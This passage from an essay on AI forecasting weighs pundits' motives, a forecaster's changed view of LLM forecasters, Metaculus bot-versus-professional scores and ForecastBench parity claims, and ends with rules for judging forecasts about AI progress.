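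Commentators need an audience, and confidence attracts one. Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton that a programme will choose a guest who predicts a coup over one who expects little change. In his study, pundits who got more media attention were less accurate. Gardner and Tetlock explain that famous pundits avoid contests that would score them because a bad result would hurt their reputation, and even a good one would probably disappoint fans who imagine they see much further than other people. AI's critics and enthusiasts both have this reason not to say what would prove them wrong. Marcus, who keeps offering large public bets, is an exception.

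But a motive is poor evidence that a claim is false. People have reasons to exaggerate in both directions, so anyone who judges claims by motive can find a reason to reject the side they already dislike. Williams argues that nobody should completely dismiss the leaders of AI companies, because they have built an enormous industry on technology that works. Todd says they have also been more accurate about recent progress than superforecasters, who had much less to gain.

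Motives matter most when outsiders can't check a claim. Alpöge published the Riemann proof in the same week as Anthropic's share sale, when good news was especially valuable, but the timing doesn't make the proof any less correct because a computer checked every step. OpenAI was judging its own work when it announced that it had built an automated research intern, so its interest in a favorable result is a good reason to ask for more evidence.

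### A forecaster changes his mind

On 31 July 2025 the forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote in a post, *Language Models Still Can't Forecast*, that the best LLMs "still can't compete with the best human forecasters" on social and political questions. He thought they might be the wrong tool because they seemed poor at producing new insights. A year later, in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he quoted that verdict and said that AI forecasters were now close to human performance.

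A Metaculus contest supports both statements. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the score of a team of top bots against a team of professional forecasters. Zero is a draw, and a negative score means the professionals won.

| Season | Bots' score |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
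| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

De Neufville wrote his first post just after the bots' worst season. He was right about the LLMs of the time, and the gap had even been growing. But it had almost closed by the following spring.

He gives two main reasons for changing his mind. The first is that LLMs had solved important open problems in mathematics, which resolved his doubt about insight. The second is that he had come to think judgement matters less than he once did, because people often rely on it when they have no time for a full analysis. An LLM can do in half an hour what would take him a week. One AI forecaster read Ethiopian election results in Amharic to answer a question.

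That forecaster belongs to Preseen, a company de Neufville works with, so he has a stake in his new view. He also had a stake in his old view as a human forecaster. Metaculus's scores are a better guide than either of his views.

### Could AI forecasters judge these disputes?

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its benchmark. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, gives the scores as 68.9 for superforecasters, 68.8 for the best specialized AI systems, 62.8 for ordinary people and just over 61 for LLMs without special tuning. On this scale, always answering 50% would score 50 and perfect foresight would score 100. A forecaster could score 68.9 by giving a 68.9% probability to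 every event that happened and 31.1% to every event that didn't, which would produce a Brier score of about 0.10.

The superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, on different questions from the AI systems. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the AI systems are being compared with a human baseline that has not been updated. Good Judgment has an interest in the result because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the objection is sound. The Forecasting Research Institute lists the same problem among its caveats and planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

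ForecastBench also gives entrants the current market price for some questions, so a system could do fairly well by copying it. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that none of 527 forecasters clearly beat that price. Older claims of parity often relied on questions about events that had already happened. *AI forecasting in 2026* treats these claims as unreliable because the answers may have leaked to the models.

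Metaculus's contest is stronger evidence because people and bots compete directly. Its latest result is too close to show which team is better, though four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot.

AI forecasters are least reliable on the questions that matter here, though they would otherwise be attractive as neutral judges because they are cheap, can answer almost any question and have no old opinions to defend. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander 2026) reports that leading human and AI forecasters both keep underestimating AI. In the summer of 2026 they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem that year, and OpenAI announced a solution in September. About a year earlier, AI systems had also done much worse on conditional questions, which ask how likely one thing is if another happens. Anyone deciding in advance how much a test result should change their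 mind has to answer a question of this kind.

Harford worries about who controls these systems, many of which run on models from the companies whose progress is in dispute. Forecasting skill also doesn't show that a system can settle a bet. Unlike a forecast, an AI judge's ruling that a novel is "Pulitzer-caliber" can't be checked against later events. For now, opponents could reasonably ask several companies' systems for starting probabilities and leave the verdict to people both sides trust.

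### Rules for readers and policymakers

- Believe critics about failures they can demonstrate, but repeat the test on each new model. Metaculus's bots went from a heavy defeat to almost a draw in about a year.
- Ask forecasters how far they moved after their last surprise. Tetlock's hedgehogs moved less than a fifth as far as they should have.
- Average several forecasts, especially bold ones. The average hedgehog forecast beat 95% of individual hedgehogs and was about as accurate as the average fox forecast. Averaging can't remove an error that everyone shares, however, and most panels have underestimated AI, so governments should also prepare for faster progress than the average suggests.
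- Use a detailed scenario as a list of things to watch for, and don't let the detail make it seem more likely. When Tetlock split questions, such as whether Canada would break up, into many possible stories, experts gave the stories probabilities that added up to 158% on average. The foxes' total was 209%.
- Judge an outsider's argument as if you didn't know who had made it, since fame went with worse forecasts in Tetlock's study. Armstrong and Sotala suggest asking whether it would be as convincing if it came from the Archbishop of Canterbury or Warren Buffett.
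- Ask for the data, including the failures. Grace found the mistake about AI experts only because she could open the spreadsheet.
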